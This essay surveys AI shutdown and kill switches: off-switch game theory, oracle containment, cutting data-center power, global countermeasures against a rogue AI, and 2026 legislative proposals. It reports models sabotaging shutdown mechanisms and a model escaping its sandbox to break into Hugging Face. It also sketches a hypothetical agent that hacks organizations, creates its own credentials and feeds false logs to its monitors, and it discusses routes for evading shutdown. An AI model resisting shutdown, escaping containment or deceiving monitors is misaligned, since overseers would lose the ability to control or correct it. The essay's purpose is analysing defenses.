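Harriet knows everything relevant about the hotel, but a person supervising a superintelligence would lack some relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, gives each player information that the other lacks.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has code for the job, and only the robot knows whether the code is old or modern. Running old code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Running modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0, because it crashes the system, and 5 on version 2.0. Not running the code is worth 0. The four combinations of version and code are equally likely.

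If the robot always waits, she has to decide without knowing which kind of code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. They do better if the robot runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. This raises the average to 7/4, so a robot that shares her aims exactly and faces a perfectly rational person will bypass her half the time.

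If the robot can say "old" or "modern" before she decides, she can make the right choice every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a robot that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer. But they also show that letting the two exchange only a little information, or telling the person more, sometimes makes the robot defer less. A superintelligence could hardly explain everything it knew to the person holding the switch. And if it already knew everything she knew, including what she wanted, it could do just as well without ever waiting for her.

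### A rule against touching the switch

The logician Moshe Vardi proposed a much simpler solution, telling the robot to fetch the coffee without disabling its off switch. Russell replies that the robot could obey and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. He compares such rules to tax law, which people have tried and failed for thousands of years to write without loopholes. His loophole principle holds that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, humans will generally be unable to write prohibitions that prevent it. He would rather have a machine that wants to defer to humans, like a taxpayer who wants to pay.

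The tax comparison shows that rules have loopholes, but they can still be useful, since governments do collect a great deal of tax. Carey makes the best case for having a rule. When he hard-codes his robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and stop the robot if it disobeys, which gives an average payoff of 0.9 instead of a loss. This requires only one small piece of code to be right, whereas Russell's approach requires the robot's whole picture of human preferences to be right. But Carey's example also supports the loophole principle, because the faulty robot avoids the situations in which the command works if it can, and the losses then return.

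Some newer work strengthens the rule by ranking it above the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make a machine meet all five conditions in a standard definition of accepting correction if the machine can tamper with its own rewards. It proposes using several rewards in strict order, with the safety rewards ahead of the task. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, likewise rank an instruction to shut down above everything else, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. These rankings set the rule's priority, but somebody still has to define what counts as evading shutdown, and the rule won't prevent any method the definition omits, such as building a moat.

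Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, for example, requires the company's models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). This rule is a sensible answer to the moat if training makes a model follow it, but Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Written instructions alone have a poor record. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments in which language models learned that starting their next task would trigger a shutdown. Some, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over a user's requests.

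### Today's models and the switch itself

The off-switch game describes a machine that people might build. Today's language models learn to predict text and to produce answers that people or automatic graders score highly, and nobody writes a range of possible human preferences into them. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind these models, obviously corresponds to maximizing expected utility. Astral Codex Ten similarly complains that modern training has no natural place to put uncertainty about human values. Russell replied that this is true only of deep learning, and that future systems may combine it with parts that people program directly.

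Learning from people's stated preferences brings the game somewhat closer to current practice. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the person first tell the robot which of several options she prefers, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. If she sometimes misjudges options that are nearly equal, the robot defers only if it tracks its uncertainty about her tastes. A standard neural network produces a single best guess, which is not enough. In their later paper, they point out that companies usually make people pick one of two answers even when they find the two impossible to compare. Such people may choose differently the next day, and a robot that mistakes this for irrationality has less reason to defer to them.

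All these versions of the game deal with the machine's motive, on the assumption that the robot goes off when the person decides to switch it off. Within the model, a robot that gained by waiting for Harriet's decision would not copy itself onto computers that nobody controls, because that would take the decision away from her. But the game offers no way to stop a machine with some other design that has already spread, or one whose weights people have copied for themselves. To stop those machines, people need a switch that works without the machines' cooperation.

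## Sealed boxes, power cuts and physical control

The obvious way to stop a machine without its cooperation is to cut its power. An AI model runs on chips that need electricity and cooling, in buildings that people own, guard and pay for. Once the power is off, the model can't compute, however intelligent it is.

Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Without people's cooperation, he writes, an AI that wanted power would remain an "impotent brain in a vat". He quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligent machine that designs a faster chip in an instant. Somebody would still have to manufacture the chip, in a plant that needs a lot of energy and materials from all over the world.

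Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, takes the danger more seriously than Pinker but agrees that a single machine is easy to switch off. Hall quotes him in *What even is an AI kill switch?* as saying that a local cut-off is probably "technically trivial", because "you literally unplug a cable." RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) reports that Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist in Canberra, thinks an emergency shutdown is entirely practical for a centralized system that its operator fully controls. He expects shutdown to be much harder once AI programs have permission to act on other people's machines.

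### All-powerful, or easy to switch off?

Pinker also argues, against people like Russell, that a machine either is realistic and has an ordinary off switch, or lacks one only because somebody has defined it as all-powerful. He points out that a man with a screwdriver defeated HAL. Anyone can imagine a computer that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamperproof, he says, but the answer is simply not to build it.

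The complaint is partly fair, since Russell says little about how a superintelligence would protect itself. But a machine could be far better than people at making decisions and still be far from all-powerful, and it wouldn't need unlimited power to stay on. It would only have to keep a few particular people from cutting the electricity in time, perhaps by hiding that anything is wrong or by becoming too useful to switch off.

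AI could also be dangerous without being superintelligent. *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI* considers machines with very uneven abilities, which could be dangerous and still have weaknesses that people can exploit. This helps the skeptics as much as it helps Russell, because a switch is most useful against a machine that is dangerous but beatable. Deciding not to build the tamperproof computer may not be enough, because companies could end up with something close to it by adding one profitable connection after another.

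### A machine that only answers questions

Containment means letting a machine affect the world only through channels that people control. Russell discusses the best-known version, Oracle AI, on pages 161 to 163 of *Human Compatible*. His oracle can have any level of intelligence, but it can answer only with yes, no or a probability. It can read everything people have written but cannot send anything out over the Internet.

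People would have to give up robots and personal assistants, but Russell thinks an oracle they could trust would still have enormous economic value. They could ask it whether an infection causes Alzheimer's disease, for example, or whether banning autonomous weapons is a good idea.

Russell sees three difficulties. The oracle would study its own world as diligently as we study ours, including the computers it runs on and the people who ask it questions. If its objective is to give accurate answers in reasonable time, it has an incentive to get more computing power and to influence its questioners so that they ask easier questions. Nobody has yet invented a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans, let alone a superintelligent machine.

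The incentive problem is the same as the coffee robot's, and Russell suggests a partial remedy. Engineers could build an oracle that they can mathematically prove states only conclusions its information supports. That would deal with false answers, but some part of the system still has to choose which calculations to do. If that part's job is to reach strong conclusions quickly, it gains from extra computing power and from staying on.

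The firewall difficulty is less serious if no cable leaves the building. People could carry information in on disks and write the answers down by hand. A yes or no carries one bit, so at a thousand answers a day, a terabyte of weights (8 trillion bits) would take about 22 million years to copy out. This protects well against copying, but a single answer can still have large effects. For example, a government might ask whether to ban a weapon and change the law based on the answer.

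Despite the difficulties, Russell considers an oracle almost certainly easier to control than a general-purpose agent, which chooses its own actions in the real world. At a workshop in 2018, his center asked people what they would do if they knew superintelligence was coming within a decade. Russell said he would persuade developers to build an oracle instead of an agent, and use the time to make it as safe as possible. He thought developers might agree because an oracle would still be worth trillions of dollars.

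Developers have since moved "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions", as Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, puts it in his office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). His office also cites a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from its sandbox, a restricted environment for testing software, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The escape is poor evidence about oracles, because an agent's sandbox is much looser than the box around Russell's oracle, but it is better evidence about the boxes that companies actually use.

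### Cutting the power to one data center

If containment fails, people can still try cutting the power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, finds that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently cut a runaway AI's electricity lawfully and fast enough to stop it.

They treat a power cut as the last of six steps because it is the least precise and most costly. People would first have to notice the problem, then disconnect the AI from its network and cancel its passwords. The developer could shut down the model, or the data center's operator could shut down the building. If neither did, the authorities could try to make network companies cut off the site, and finally have the utility disconnect it from the grid.

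They argue that a power cut is most useful in a middle-range scenario, where a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware and no developer can shut down the software. If civilization were threatened, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data center. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new passwords for itself, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

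Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty finding the hardware, backup power on site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Finding the hardware is harder than skeptics suggest when they speak of known places, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. The sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, less visible and more numerous than the sites that could have produced it.

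Data centers have batteries and generators that keep them running when the grid fails, so cutting grid power may not shut them down right away. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Suppose a site's generators have fuel for one day and its network connection carries 10 billion bits per second. Sending a terabyte of weights takes 800 seconds, so the AI could send out more than a hundred copies before the fuel ran out. Anyone who cuts the power therefore needs to cut the network first.

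Nobody wrote electricity law with this emergency in mind. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), the rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial customer, or for a program in one building that harms people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, the realistic option is a court order, which takes time.

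The finding is about compulsion, and only in the United States. An operator who wants to turn off its own building can do so today. Colgan and colleagues also accept that a power cut is unlikely to work against an AI that can quickly set itself up elsewhere. Counting from the moment it starts to move, people succeed only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to cut the power < time to get a copy running elsewhere

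A court case makes the second of these times very long. The time on the right is longer for a large model that needs scarce chips, which is the skeptics' best reason for hope.

### When the copies are everywhere

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options the United States could carry out alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world, or was about to, and threatened humanity and the US government's survival.

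The most violent is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One explosion produces a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometers. To cover a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometers of land, the United States would need about

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

Even then the computers might survive, because buildings weaken the pulse. Metal siding without windows reduces it tenfold. The power grid is more vulnerable, so the pulse might harm people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

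Shutting down the Internet would make it harder for the copies to spread and coordinate but would not remove any of them. There are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer thinks physically disconnecting all of it in time would be impossible. Disabling the system that turns website names into numerical addresses looks easier, since American organizations run most of its central servers, but a capable AI could use the addresses directly. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks and emergency services would lose their connections, and people would have to find the remaining copies without the Internet. This supports Russell's remark about "the plumbing of our civilization" much better than smart contracts do.

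Vermeer's last option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI. One kind of program would use up the computing power that the rogue system needs, and another, which he calls hunter/killer AI, would find and delete its copies. The hunters could use whole data centers, while the rogue system would have to steal its computing power. But hunters restricted enough for people to control may be too restricted to win. Vermeer considers this option more promising than the others but still highly speculative.

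Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. He deliberately left out local measures, so the study is not evidence against ordinary power cuts. He writes that if authorities can identify the target, cutting power to a group of data centers or a region might be better than using nuclear weapons.

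### The kill switches proposed in 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, politicians on both sides of the Atlantic began to argue about mandatory kill switches. They used the term for switches that would stop very different things.

On 23 July, Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Such a company would have to be able to stop its model from running and cut off its users. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order it to do so, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

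An incident counts as serious if unintended conduct by the AI kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. It also counts if the AI sabotages a shutdown or hides its actions from a monitoring system, so the Secretary could act before anyone died. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day.

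The bill would work best on a company's own service. It would probably fail in the Brown illustration. The firm running the agent is too small for the bill to cover unless the Secretary widened the definitions, and the developer has no control over the firm's copy. Colgan and colleagues make a similar complaint about current proposals, which they say concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. The bill was still in committee in September.

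That month Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that kill switches might have to become mandatory. He also raised the possibility of letting outsiders check them (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Jack Clark*). He said that many companies, including Anthropic, already had ways to shut down their systems (Anadolu Ajansı, *Anthropic'in kurucu ortağından "acil kapatma düğmesinin" zorunlu hale gelebileceği mesajı*). He left the details to a wider debate about policy. Outside checks would be useful because a company can otherwise say that its switch works without having tested it.

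British lawmakers wanted to go further. Members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. In the Commons, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting a minister turn off data centers or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk", according to Computer Weekly.

The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is very worried about superintelligence,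 agreed that such a switch would do little to protect people in Britain from systems built in the United States.

That is a good objection to blocking a foreign company's service, but it is weak against Sobel's power over data centers. A dangerous system might be running in a British data center, and it would then be very useful for a minister to be able to turn it off.

| Proposal | What it would stop | Who would decide |
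|---|---|---|
| Cutting off one agent's computing power | One running process | Whoever deployed the agent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A large company's service | US Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Clark's suggestion | A company's own systems | Left open |
| Sobel's amendment | A data center or an AI system | A UK government minister |
| Vermeer's global options | As many copies as possible, everywhere | The US government |

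### Resistance, location and authority

A shutdown can fail because the machine resists, because nobody can find it, or because the people who could stop it are unwilling or have no authority to act. Russell's argument is about resistance, the only one of these that depends on superintelligence. A simple program can be hard to find, and a court takes just as long to act however intelligent the system is. But Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could deliberately cause the other failures by deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown.

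Early detection is most useful against resistance while a machine is still bad at hiding its aims. It has to come from instruments the machine cannot alter, such as meters on the power and network cables, because the agent in the Brown illustration falsified its own logs. *Can't we just unplug it?* says that unplugging may fail because, among other reasons, people may not notice a machine has gained power until it is too late. It also says that faster shutdown mechanisms might help a little.

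Some precautions work even if the machine foresees them. Reading about a circuit breaker that only a human hand can move doesn't help a machine move it. But the machine may still be able to persuade the person who operates the breaker, so even a good breaker depends on that person resisting persuasion.

Governments and companies can prepare to locate an AI system by keeping records of where specialized chips are and who rents them. This should work fairly well for large data centers in cooperative countries, but badly for small sites, foreign sites and copies of open weights. Detecting an attack also doesn't reveal where it comes from. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants playing senior US officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who or what was behind the attack emerged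 as a key need.

Detection helps least when people are unwilling to act, because they can see the danger and still leave the machine on. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* draws a warning from OpenAI's board, which fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He was back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Although the case involved a person rather than a machine, the board had the formal authority to act and still could not enforce its decision. Vermeer told Hall that companies have an incentive not to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because they would lose money and fall behind competitors if they shut a system down.

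Preparation can do more about authority than about the other obstacles. Legislators can decide in advance who gives the order, and operators can practice carrying it out. For severe cases, OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" that need no human decision, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Mark Nitzberg, who directs the center that Russell founded, suggests building chips that stop unless they receive a signal from the authorities every minute. If the authorities failed to decide, the machine would then turn off instead of staying on. But chips already in use lack this feature, and the machine could try to persuade whoever sends the signal.

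Preparation can also make a shutdown less disruptive. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, told AFP that cutting off computing power will get harder as more of daily life depends on AI, because legitimate services will stop too. A hospital with a working backup has much less reason to oppose a shutdown, and the House bill would have the Secretary consider requiring companies to be able to move essential services to a backup system or an earlier model.
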